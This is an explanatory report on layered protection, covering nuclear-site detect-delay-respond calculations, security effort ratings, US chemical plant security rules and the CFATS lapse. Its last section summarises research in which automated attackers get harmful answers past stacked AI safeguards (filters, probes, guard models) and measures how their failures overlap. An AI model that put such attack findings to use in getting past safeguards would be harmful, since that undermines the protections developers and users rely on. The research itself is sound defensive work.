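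The last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time is the critical detection point. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defines the probability of interruption as the chance of detecting the intruder at or before that point. Here it is 0.9, because the inner sensor comes too late to count. If the guards win eight encounters in ten once they arrive, then

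effectiveness = chance of interruption × chance that the guards win = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Harold Bennett (1977) published an early version of the method, *EASI*, which ran on a programmable pocket calculator. The table shows what happens when the site changes one thing at a time, assuming the sensors miss independently.

| Change to the site | Chance of interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.72 |
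| 70 seconds more delay outside the fence | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 70 seconds more delay after the inner sensor | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Guards arrive 70 seconds sooner | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Guards arrive 70 seconds later | 0 | 0 |

Extra delay outside the fence adds nothing in this calculation, because nobody knows yet that the intruder is there. The same delay behind the inner door gives the guards time to respond to the second sensor. LOPA credits a layer for the share of events it stops, but this calculation can credit a wall even if every intruder eventually gets through it.

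The same reasoning applies to theft, except that the thief also has to get out. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee assume that guards take 100 seconds to respond, and compare this with the time the thief still needs to escape. The thief takes 60 seconds to free the item from its fastenings, 10 to leave through an emergency exit, 30 to reach the fence, and 10 to get over it. An alarm when the thief starts on the fastenings leaves the guards 110 seconds, which is just enough, but an alarm at the emergency exit leaves 50, which is too little.

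Real times vary, so the drop to zero in the last row is too abrupt. Bennett's model represents this variation with a bell curve. If the guards' margin at the first site has a standard deviation of 60 seconds, they arrive in time after 84% of fence alarms and 16% of inner alarms. The chance of interruption then falls from 0.9 to about 0.77, and effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.62. An owner who plans with average times will therefore overrate a site with a small margin.

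Because an attacker can choose the route, analysts map the ways into a site and rate the whole site by the least protected one. If nine routes score 0.9 and one through the loading dock scores 0.5, the site scores 0.5. LOPA would instead weight each route by how often it is used, which an attacker can change at will. Rating by the least protected route doesn't require analysts to predict the attacker's choice, but it covers only the routes they thought to include. It also works poorly for insiders, because an employee may have the authority to pass a layer that would delay anyone else. Sandia National Laboratories has analysts assess insiders separately, by hand.

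The same course text teaches with the multiplication that produced 0.72, but calls it a "now-discredited" way to rate a single route. In practice, analysts add detail to the route and then simulate the whole attack. One reason to prefer this is that the two probabilities can fall together, just as the tank's layers failed together when they shared a valve. For example, a diversion that draws off half the guards makes the rest arrive later and face a harder fight.

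A current dispute over American reactors concerns response time. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule that was open for comment until 27 July 2026, would end the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant. Owners could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them if the Commission approved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that local police could be delayed by other duties and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

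At the example site, police who arrive ten minutes after the alarm would be five minutes too late, so the site would need more than five extra minutes of delay inside the fence. A reactor with very heavy barriers might provide that much delay. The NRC would require owners who choose the alternative to analyze their own sites, so the quality of those analyses will matter more than the general argument about police.

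### What a rating by effort promises

Security engineers also rate individual products by how much effort it takes to defeat them. For example, UL, an American testing company, gives burglary-resistant safes ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30. To earn TL-15, a safe's door must withstand 15 minutes of attack by skilled testers with ordinary hand and power tools. Only time spent working on the safe counts, and the testers may study its construction drawings beforehand.

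Engineers can use a rating in minutes directly in the detect-delay-respond calculation. A 15-minute safe with an alarm and police ten minutes away protects its contents better than a 30-minute safe in a shop left unwatched for a long weekend. But the rating applies only to the tools the testers used and the parts of the safe they attacked. It doesn't cover attacks with a cutting torch, which have a separate rating, or theft by someone who finds the combination in a manager's desk drawer.

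Cryptographers measure protection by the work factor, the amount of computation that the best known attack needs. If the only attack is to try every key, each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, a billion such computers would need about ten trillion years. Strengthening this layer takes almost no extra resources, which is rare in physical security.

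A second layer of encryption can add far less protection than people expect. A message encrypted twice with separate 56-bit keys can be broken with about as much computation as a 57-bit key requires, rather than the 112 bits their combined length suggests, though the attack also needs an enormous amount of storage. An attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can work forwards from the plain text and backwards from the encrypted text until the results match. The layers are separate and both work as designed, but because the attacker can work from both sides, the effort needed to break each layer adds instead of multiplying.

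A work factor is also valid only until someone finds a better attack, and it covers only the mathematics. Ross Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2001), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, notes that attackers easily got around military-grade encryption in commercial products through other weaknesses. The chapter also mentions many cryptographic schemes that were proved secure and later broken, usually because the proof rested on an unrealistic assumption.

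The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer products, rates a wider range of attacks. Its evaluation method scores each attack on five factors, and the total is the attack potential the attacker needs.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
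| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded design details |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited | 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-built tools |

Suppose an expert (6 points) defeats a product in a month (4), using restricted documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, which falls in the moderate band of 14 to 19, so the product fails if it has to resist attackers of moderate potential. If someone later publishes a tool that lets anybody repeat the attack in an afternoon, the total drops to about zero, even though the product hasn't changed.

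What a certificate means also depends on who looked for attacks and for how long. Anderson describes insurers' laboratories that give an evaluator a fixed budget, perhaps two weeks or $15,000, to look for flaws in a burglar alarm. A pass means that the evaluator found nothing serious within that budget. Insurers bear the losses if the alarm is bad, but under the Common Criteria the manufacturer pays the laboratory, and Anderson argues that this encourages manufacturers to shop around for the easiest laboratory. Laboratories can lose their licences for poor work, which partly offsets the pressure to be lenient.

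He also warns that the documents are hard to read. The Common Criteria requirements for smart cards, for example, state that competent attackers will still get through, but in language that a lay buyer probably won't understand. Researchers have since begun to rate AI safeguards by effort too, measuring how long skilled people need to break them.

### Safeguards that an opponent can't reach

An effort rating can fall suddenly when somebody finds a flaw, and as in the reactor example, a plant may then miss its target whatever hardware it buys. Some engineers therefore look for protection that doesn't depend on keeping the attacker out. Security PHA Review, a method from a 2019 book by Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone, starts from the plant's existing process hazard analysis (PHA), the study that lists what could go wrong. For each serious scenario, reviewers ask whether someone could both cause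 the initiating event and disable every safeguard through a computer. If so, they look for at least one safeguard that nobody can hack.

A pressure relief valve is the usual example of a safeguard with no controller to break into, because a spring holds it shut until the pressure overcomes the spring. A float inside the petrol tank that mechanically closes the inlet valve could stop the tank from overflowing, which a relief valve would not do. The tank's other three layers rely on electronics. Together they fail about once in 10,000 demands when the hazard is a stuck gauge, but perhaps every time against an intruder who controls them all. If the float valve fails one time in ten, it would still stop nine in ten of that intruder's attempts.

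"Cannot be hacked" means only that a network intruder cannot reach the device. Someone on the site can still disable a relief valve by shutting the block valve beneath it, as maintenance staff sometimes do by mistake. The review is also only as complete as the hazard study it starts from, which may omit combinations of actions that only an attacker would try.

Idaho National Laboratory, which carries out nuclear and energy research for the US government, has a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It works in the opposite direction, starting with the few events that would do an organisation the most damage and assuming that a capable attacker will get in. A team traces which equipment each event depends on and works out how an attacker could use that equipment to cause the event. Engineers then change the plant so that the attack can no longer cause it, for instance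 by replacing a digital control with a mechanical one.

This is cheaper than securing every computer because the list of disasters is much shorter than the list of software flaws, but lesser events get no attention. StJohn-Green describes a related academic approach, which studies how a system could enter a dangerous state instead of looking for individual flaws. He thinks that with such methods, somebody still has to deal with the flaws found once the system is in use.

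Keeping less of the dangerous material protects against every route to harm at once. After an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for this with the slogan "what you don't have, can't leak". He was thinking of accidents, but a smaller stock helps even more against an attacker.

Suppose a plant halves its stock of a toxic gas and takes twice as many deliveries. Unloading accidents may happen twice as often, but each can release only half as much, so the expected total release stays the same. The most an attacker could release falls by half.

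In 2009, a year after the explosion at Institute threw debris at a tank of methyl isocyanate, Bayer announced that it would cut its stock of the chemical there by 80 per cent. The wastewater plant that serves Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine gas to a form of bleach soon after the 2001 attacks. Such changes can move a hazard elsewhere, because bleach is usually made from chlorine and smaller stocks can put more tankers on the road. The American debate over chemical plant security came to include whether the law should require such changes.

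The NRC's proposal would reward this kind of design with lighter rules on vetting and monitoring staff. To qualify, owners would have to show, without relying on guards, sensors or operators, that no attack on their reactor could cause a serious release. The proposal also asks designers of new reactors to resolve security problems through engineering where possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to another change. Guards currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core, but under the proposal they would only have to keep radiation releases below a set dose. The group argues that this would permit a release larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

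### Testing by attack

Security engineers also pay people to attack the protection. At nuclear sites the largest tests are force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers take on the guards. Like other red teaming, these exercises can reveal routes that the analysts overlooked, and they test the guards, sensors and procedures together.

Tests are much better at finding faults than at establishing a probability. The detection rates in the interruption calculation come from performance tests, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2015). If a fence sensor detects nine testers out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If guards win four of five yearly exercises, their true chance of winning could be as low as 28%. Supporting the 0.8 in the example would therefore take many more exercises or a credible simulation. Guards who know an exercise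 is coming may also be more alert than on an ordinary night.

Under an NRC proposal, plants would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that existing guard forces have consistently shown they are ready, but it asked for comments on whether new reactors, which have no such record, should get the same reductions.

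Defenders of software have to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one, so even heavy testing can leave them exposed. Anderson imagines a product with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one flaw in the first year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

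The numbers improve if many flaws have the same cause. A programming tool that prevents a whole class of errors can remove thousands of flaws at once, which no realistic amount of testing would do. How testers are paid also matters. In one American scheme for nuclear weapons and space software, a competitor checks the developer's work and earns more if it finds more faults.

A test that starts from outside may spend all its time on the outer layers, so computer security teams often assume a breach. They give the red team a working password or a place on the office network, then measure how far it gets and how long it takes anyone to notice. This approach suits attacks like the one on the Saudi refinery, where the intruders reached the safety controllers through the office network.

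An analyst can do a simple version on paper, by setting each layer's failure probability to 1 in turn.

| Layer that an opponent already controls | Tank explosions per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 |
| High-level alarm | 0.0001 |
| Safety instrumented system | 0.001 |
| Gas detector | 0.0001 |

The tank depends most on its safety system, so a breach there would do the most harm. As in the reactor example, these figures assume that an ordinary fault starts the overflow. An attacker who can start an overflow deliberately has to get past only the remaining layers, and may control several of them through the same network.

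### Where safety and security conflict

Safety engineers want equipment to fail safe, so a broken part doesn't endanger people, while security engineers want it to fail secure, so a broken part doesn't let intruders in. These goals can conflict in an electric lock on an office door. If the lock opens when the power fails, people can escape a fire, but a thief can also get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, it keeps the thief out but may trap staff inside.

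An ordinary exit bar is enough in most cases, because it opens the door from the inside without a key while the outside stays locked. But it also helps a thief who is already inside, like the one in ORNL's example, who leaves through an emergency exit in 10 seconds. American fire codes allow some exits to sound an alarm and hold the door shut for 15 seconds, provided that the door unlocks at once when a fire alarm sounds. With such a lock, the thief would need 125 seconds instead of 110 to escape after starting on the fastenings, and the guards' margin would grow from 10 seconds to 25. The 15-second delay matters far less to people leaving an ordinary building than to the guards.

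Shut-off valves raise the same question. The tank's inlet valve should close if it loses power or its signal, because a stopped delivery is safer than an overflow. But an intruder who can interfere with the signal can then stop deliveries at any time. For petrol, that is a nuisance but much better than an explosion. In other plants, a sudden shutdown is dangerous, or a valve has to open to let cooling water in, so engineers must work out which failure is worse for each device. StJohn-Green points out that IEC 62859, an international standard for nuclear control systems, lists examples of such conflicts, but that readers could take it to mean that security should wait until the safety design is finished.

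The two professions also differ over publishing what went wrong. The Chemical Safety Board's reports on Illiopolis and Institute describe how the safeguards failed, so that other plants can fix the same faults. Publishing these details does not make a gauge more likely to stick. But a study of routes into a nuclear site could help an attacker a great deal, because it would show where the critical detection point is, and therefore how long the attacker must avoid being seen.

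Secrecy about the threat can make protection harder to judge. Under one approach the IAEA describes, a regulator prescribes specific measures without telling owners about the threat behind them, so an owner can't easily tell whether a change on the site has made a measure useless. Secrecy can also hide poor work, since outsiders can't check a claim of "high assurance" against an attacker whose numbers they don't know.

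Anderson notes that academics usually publish the attacks they discover and government scientists usually don't. In software, the usual compromise is to keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix. This works less well in plants, where owners may leave a controller unpatched for years because installing the fix means stopping production.

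## Security rules for chemical plants after 2001

American chemical plants had to plan for a catastrophic release long before anyone required them to plan for an attack. The main accident rule is the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1996. It covers any site that keeps more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process, which included over 15,000 sites by 2000. According to the Federal Register (1999), each site needs a five-year accident history, a prevention programme, an emergency response programme and an analysis of how a release would affect the area outside the site. Sites with the more dangerous processes must also do a process hazard analysis, the kind of study that supplies LOPA with its scenarios.

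The off-site analysis includes a worst-case estimate of how far a toxic cloud would travel and how many people live within that distance. EPA wanted the public to read this estimate because it thought neighbours who understood a hazard would press the company to reduce it. But the same figures could help an attacker choose a target.

### Who may read the worst case

EPA designed an electronic form so that it could put every plan on the internet. The FBI and intelligence officials objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the plant where an attack would do the most damage. EPA posted the plans without the worst-case results, but *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (Department of Justice and EPA, 2000) explains that people could still request those results under freedom of information law.

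The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (U.S. Congress, 1999) blocked such requests for a year and told the government to assess how much posting the data online would increase the risk of terrorism and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. Officials who wilfully leaked the data faced fines of up to $1 million a year in total, but not prison.

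The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) addressed the first question and concluded that posting the data would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. EPA examined an older public register of toxic emissions to answer the second. Factories that the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Industry commenters replied that costs and other regulations explained most of the cuts, and that big polluters were a poor comparison for small ones. EPA agreed that the cuts had several causes, but found that even low emitters with bad press had cut more than similar factories without it.

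The August 2000 rule was a compromise. Anyone who shows photo identification can read paper copies for up to ten sites a month, located anywhere in the country, in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Readers may take handwritten notes but not copies. They can also ask EPA whether an address lies in a danger zone, but EPA does not tell them which plant is responsible, according to EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). The reading-room rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, in August 2026.

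The monthly limit hampers attackers much more than neighbours. A resident can read plans for the nearest few plants in one visit, but one person reading ten a month would need 125 years to read 15,000. A hundred people could do it in 15 months, and someone who already has a plant in mind needs only one visit. The limit therefore mostly prevents people from ranking the whole country's plants by how many people each could kill.

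Critics pointed out that accidents were causing deaths and damage, while nobody could cite a successful terrorist attack on an American chemical plant. The departments replied that police had recently stopped two plots, and that a release designed to do maximum harm could be far worse than an accident. They admitted that they did not have enough information to estimate how many deaths each policy would prevent or cause. They also argued that posting the data would help attackers at once, while public pressure would take years to make plants safer. That argument is weaker over a long period, because the safety benefits would accumulate.

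Secrecy was also incomplete from the start. Some companies had already put their worst cases in public summaries, and the departments conceded that a skilled person could calculate similar figures from other public data. Secrecy made the information harder for an attacker to get, but not impossible.

A 2024 rule required plants to give hazard information to members of the public who asked for it. In February 2026 EPA proposed dropping that duty, removing the map from its public database, and limiting searches of it to a county or a facility's name, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). EPA again gave plant security as a reason.

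### Assessing a plant as an attacker would

After September 2001 the industry needed a way to study attacks as systematically as it studied accidents. Sandia National Laboratories adapted its work on nuclear sites, CCPS wrote guidelines for chemical companies, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) produced a guide with the refiners' association. API made its approach a formal standard, API 780, in 2013. The methods differ in forms and scales, but each produces a security vulnerability assessment, a study of how someone could deliberately cause harm at a site and what would stop them.

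The team first lists the site's assets. For a fuel depot, these include the tanks, the control room, the power supply and the petrol, which somebody might steal. The team rates how bad the loss or misuse of each asset would be, assuming for the moment that an attack succeeds.

The team then describes the threats, meaning the people who might attack. The usual categories are outsiders, insiders, and outsiders with inside help. For each, the team considers aims, skills, equipment and past behaviour, using police or government intelligence if it can get any. Small depots often can't, so they may have to work from generic descriptions.

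The team then rates how attractive each asset would be to each kind of attacker, a step with no equivalent in accident analysis. A terrorist might want a tank beside a housing estate, a thief might prefer drums that fit in a van, and a protester might choose the head office. API 780 uses these ratings to help judge how likely an attack on a particular asset is, since few sites have any record of attacks.

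The team then looks for vulnerabilities by working through how an attack would unfold and which existing measures would interrupt it. CCPS lets a team either write out detailed attack scenarios or check whether each important asset is protected well enough for its value. Writing scenarios takes longer but can reveal combinations that a checklist would miss. Sandia's method relies on the detect, delay and respond sequence used at nuclear sites.

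Finally, the team combines the ratings to rank the risks, using a version of threat times vulnerability times consequence. It proposes countermeasures for the highest risks, such as a fence, a second guard, a smaller stock or a valve that no network can reach. The team then rates the site again with the countermeasures in place to see whether the improvement is worth the cost.

Re-rating a site after a security upgrade can miss risk that moves to other sites. Suppose a depot's new fence cuts its vulnerability rating from 4 to 2, halving its risk score. If the attacker goes to another company's depot instead, the public is no safer. The first owner has no reason to count the added risk to the second depot, which is one argument for a regulator who can compare sites.

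The petrol tank from the start of this report shows which questions change.

| Question about an overflow | Process hazard analysis | Security vulnerability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A gauge that sticks | A person who wants the tank to overflow |
| How likely is it? | About once in ten years, from failure records | A judgement about who might attack, and whether this tank appeals to them |
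| Which safeguards count? | Those that do not depend on the gauge or on each other | Those that this person can't reach, disable or avoid |
| When does it happen? | During any delivery | During the delivery the attacker chooses |
| What else could go wrong? | Other faults, such as a leaking pipe | Theft, contamination, or damage to several tanks at once |

The fourth row can greatly change the result. Suppose the wind carries vapour towards the neighbouring offices one day in five, and the offices are full a quarter of the time. An accident analyst might multiply the frequency of mass casualties by 0.2 and by 0.25, which makes them 20 times rarer. Luck of this kind limited the casualties at Buncefield. An attacker can wait for a weekday with the right wind, so the assessment should not apply either reduction.

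Each study still needs information from the other. Process engineers know which events would be catastrophic and how quickly they develop, which security staff rarely know, but security staff know who has keys to the control room.

### The anti-terrorism standards

For several years after 2001 these assessments were mostly voluntary at plants that no other security law covered. In late 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate high-risk chemical plants, and in 2007 the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. CISA, the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, later ran the programme.

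The rule started with a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity. The department listed chemicals for three reasons: an attacker could release them on site, steal or divert them to make a weapon, or sabotage them so that they cause harm later. The second and third reasons went beyond the accident rule. For example, a few drums of an ingredient for explosives may not endanger the neighbours while they stay in the warehouse, but a thief could use them to make a bomb.

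A site that held a listed chemical above its threshold filled in an online screening survey. If the department judged the site high-risk, it assigned a provisional tier from 1, the most dangerous, to 4. The owner then submitted a security vulnerability assessment, which the department used to set a final tier. The rule required much the same steps as the industry methods, and owners had to identify the site's important assets and existing layers of protection.

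The owner next wrote a site security plan to meet 18 performance standards, including ones for the perimeter, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. The standards set the results a site had to achieve, which were more demanding for higher tiers, and let the owner choose the methods. Congress had barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. Inspectors visited to check the plan, and the department could order an owner to correct failures.

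By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, or 7% of the roughly 45,000 American facilities with hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. CISA aimed to inspect each site every two years. HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, written from CISA's point of view, reports about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found security gaps.

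The law exempted public water systems, wastewater plants and sites regulated under the maritime security law, some of which were large hazards. A port terminal that received petrol by ship, for example, could fall outside the programme. The Washington wastewater plant that stopped using chlorine gas was also exempt, so CFATS could not have required that change.

The European Union also has separate laws for the two subjects. The Seveso III Directive covers major accidents at chemical plants, and the NIS2 Directive covers chemical manufacturers' cybersecurity.

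### How the tiers were calculated

A site's tier determined how much security it had to buy. The department's risk formula had three terms, consequence, vulnerability and threat. In April 2013, when about 3,500 sites had tiers, federal auditors reported that the department ranked sites mainly by how many people an attack might kill or injure. It left out economic damage, although its own rule called for including it, and it treated every site as equally vulnerable. It also ignored differences in threat for most sites, which were listed because someone might steal their chemicals.

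Leaving out economic damage is hard to defend. A plant that is the only source of an important drug ingredient might rank low because few people live nearby.

Treating sites as equally vulnerable is easier to justify, because otherwise a site with a good fence could be given weaker standards that no longer required the fence. The IAEA's advice to ignore a nuclear site's existing defences has the same purpose. A ranking by consequence also stays the same when an attacker changes plans. But it directs attention to the largest stocks, even if a smaller one next to an unguarded road is easier to steal.

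The department revised its calculation in 2016, but GAO wrote in 2026 that CFATS had identified high-risk sites mainly by the quantities and concentrations of the chemicals they held or planned to hold.

### Should the law require safer chemicals?

Ranking sites by quantity gives owners a reason to keep less. A site could drop into a lower tier, or out of the programme, by cutting its stock below the threshold, and sites regularly moved in and out. The accident rule may have had a similar effect. In 2000, commenters told EPA that many companies had already reduced their stocks to avoid regulation.

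But thresholds give the biggest sites only a weak incentive to cut their stocks. If the threshold is 10 tonnes, an owner with 12 tonnes can escape the rules by giving up two, while an owner with 100 tonnes would have to give up 90. Environmental groups and some trade unions therefore wanted a direct requirement that owners consider safer chemicals or smaller stocks and adopt them where practical. They made Kletz's point that a plant can't leak what it doesn't have. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the department require such changes at the highest-risk sites, but the Senate did not pass it.

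Chemical companies answered that "safer" has no agreed measure. A solvent may be less toxic but more flammable, and smaller stocks need more deliveries. They also argued that process engineers already weigh these choices and that security officials lack the knowledge to overrule them. The last point has some force against a security agency but less against EPA, which regulates process safety and took up the idea itself.

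The accident rule has changed direction with each administration since. In 2017 EPA adopted a requirement that companies analyse safer technology, then rescinded it in 2019 before they had to comply, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). A 2024 rule restored the analysis for refineries and chemical manufacturers with the more dangerous processes. Some of them would also have to adopt at least one practicable passive measure, meaning one that works without power or an operator, such as a containment wall, or other measures that give equal protection. The compliance date is May 2027.

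EPA's February 2026 proposal would remove both duties from existing processes and require only an initial analysis for new ones, on the grounds that such analyses work best during design. Processes are cheapest to change at that stage, but chemical plants run for decades, so a rule limited to new processes would not cover most of today's stocks. Bayer, for example, cut its methyl isocyanate at Institute after the plant had been running for years.

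EPA also cites a drop in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). This large drop happened without the 2024 duties, but we can't tell from it how much further those duties would have reduced accidents. It is also no evidence about attacks, because the count covers only accidents. According to Mondaq, EPA expected to publish the final rule in late 2026.

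### The lapse of July 2023

Congress never made CFATS permanent, so it had to keep renewing the programme. In July 2023 the House passed a two-year renewal by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before its summer recess, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

CISA immediately lost the power to make sites report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme. Because sites no longer had to report, CISA could only estimate how many more had acquired dangerous chemicals. Four months later it put the number at about 200, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

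Industry representatives and CISA officials both told GAO that losing CFATS's checks for terrorist ties was the most significant security challenge for high-risk sites. CFATS had required sites to screen employees and unescorted visitors, and only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people at a cost of around $500,000 a year.

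The department says the checks identified 13 people on the watchlist. That is about one in 38,000 of those checked, and being on the list does not prove that someone planned an attack. CISA had been checking about 300 new names a day. If hiring continued at that pace, roughly 350,000 people had gained access unchecked by early October 2026, and about nine of them would be on the list if the rate of matches stayed the same. That rate may be too low, because it came from a period when applicants knew that the government would check them. Someone with terrorist ties who stayed away from these plants before 2023 has less reason to do so now.

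Nobody has measured how the lapse affected security at the plants. CISA had not assessed the effects by June 2026, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could review. The most alarming estimates come from the agency that wanted its powers back, and GAO interviewed too few companies to represent the industry. Owners may have kept most of the fences, cameras and alarms they had already bought, but the checks on new staff could not continue in the same way because they depended on the government.

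ChemLock, the voluntary replacement, offers free assessments and training. It expanded after CFATS lapsed but has since shrunk. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency dropped most of its on-site assessments. The administration's 2026 budget request removed $40 million and 178 posts because CFATS had ended, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call and had lost contacts they could talk to frankly about weaknesses without fear of a penalty.

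The programme had still not been renewed in autumn 2026. In a letter of 24 August, the department confirmed that it could no longer require sites to report chemicals, accept inspections or carry out their security plans. On 8 September GAO recommended that CISA set up voluntary watchlist checks, and seek new legal powers if it needed them. The department refused, citing the legal, privacy and resource problems of collecting personal data without a regulatory framework. It said its existing guidance to companies was enough.

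## Do the layers around an AI model fail together?

Chemical companies can draw on decades of accident reports to learn which of their safeguards fail together. AI developers have much less evidence. They now put several safeguards around each model, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how much the failures of those safeguards overlap.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement of three layers. An input filter, usually another AI model, screens each request. The developer trains the main model to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers can add account monitoring, in which software and staff look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and can close the account.

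Developers call this defence in depth, a term from security and nuclear engineering. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a protection against misuse. The magazine Foom also names Anthropic and Microsoft as developers that take this approach.

Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal of layering with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten safeguards would fail together only once in ten billion times.

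### What the layers share

If a developer trains the input and output filters on the same examples of dangerous requests, both will probably be weak on any danger that the examples leave out.

The layers can also share *a model*. A developer might build a filter from the main model, or use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Anything that distorts that activity could mislead both the probe and the model.

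Separately built models can still have the same blind spots because they learn from much of the same text. Yang cites earlier research in which models from different companies agreed in most of the cases where both were wrong. The software engineers' difficulty model also showed that even two layers with nothing in common will fail together if some inputs are hard for every layer.

Account monitoring may overlap least with the other layers, because it tracks a customer's behaviour over time rather than a single request. None of the measurements below include it.

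### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The safeguards were two filters that look for unnatural text, two probes, a guard model trained to recognise harmful requests, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a request and follows the majority. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard separately, and another AI model judged whether it succeeded.

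The researchers measured overlap with a statistic called φ (phi). If two layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of requests, then

φ = (share that both miss − *p*₁*p*₂) ÷ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A φ of 0 means the layers miss the same requests only as often as chance would predict, and a φ of 1 means they miss exactly the same ones. For example, if two layers each miss 74% of requests, 55% of requests would get past both if the layers were independent, and 67% would if φ were 0.62.

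In the first version of the study, φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 measurable pairs. The layers missed up to 17 percentage points more requests together than multiplication predicted. This looked like strong evidence of a shared weakness, which the researchers had expected because all seven safeguards surround the same model.

The revised version added a control in which the researchers attacked the model three times with no safeguards. The average φ between those runs was 0.62. The researchers also corrected a flaw in the earlier design. Attacks on different safeguards could follow the same random path, in which case two safeguards that did nothing would have produced nearly identical results.

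In the new data, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model. The highest value was 0.026 above the control, while the three control comparisons differed from one another by up to 0.094. So the experiment found no pair of safeguards that failed together more than two attacks on the bare model succeeded together.

Most of the overlap comes from differences between the requests. Suppose a model answers the same 70 of 100 requests whichever safeguard a developer uses, and refuses the other 30. Any two safeguards will then have a φ of 1, even if they work in different ways. When Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for how often the bare model answered each request, the average φ fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second model, Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, the same adjustment reduced φ by only 34%.

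The layers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, so any cause of shared failure rules it out. But the cause does affect the remedy. If two layers fail together because they share a part, a developer can replace one of them. If they fail together because the model readily answers certain requests, the developer has to change the model or find a safeguard that stops those requests in particular.

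### What the assembled stack let through

The guard model did nearly all the work, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it.

| Six safeguards, no guard model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 74% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, by multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
| All six, by counting requests that beat each one separately | 47% |
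| All six, attacked together | 57% |

I got the 14% by multiplying the published rates. It is far too low, mainly because every rate includes requests that the bare model would not have answered anyway, so multiplying counts the model's own refusals six times. Some companies made a similar mistake after Buncefield when they counted one gauge in several layers.

Counting the requests that beat all six safeguards in separate attacks avoids that error, but still underestimates the share that got through the assembled stack by ten percentage points. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. The attack doesn't succeed on the same requests every time, so requiring it to succeed in several separate runs lowers the count even without safeguards. If the outcomes of two attacks on the bare model had a φ of 0.62, both would succeed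 on 67% of requests, seven points below the 74% for a single attack. The gaps were similar, at seven to nine points, for the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers assembled.

With the guard model included, 2.3% of requests got through all seven layers, compared with 3.0% that got through the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped.

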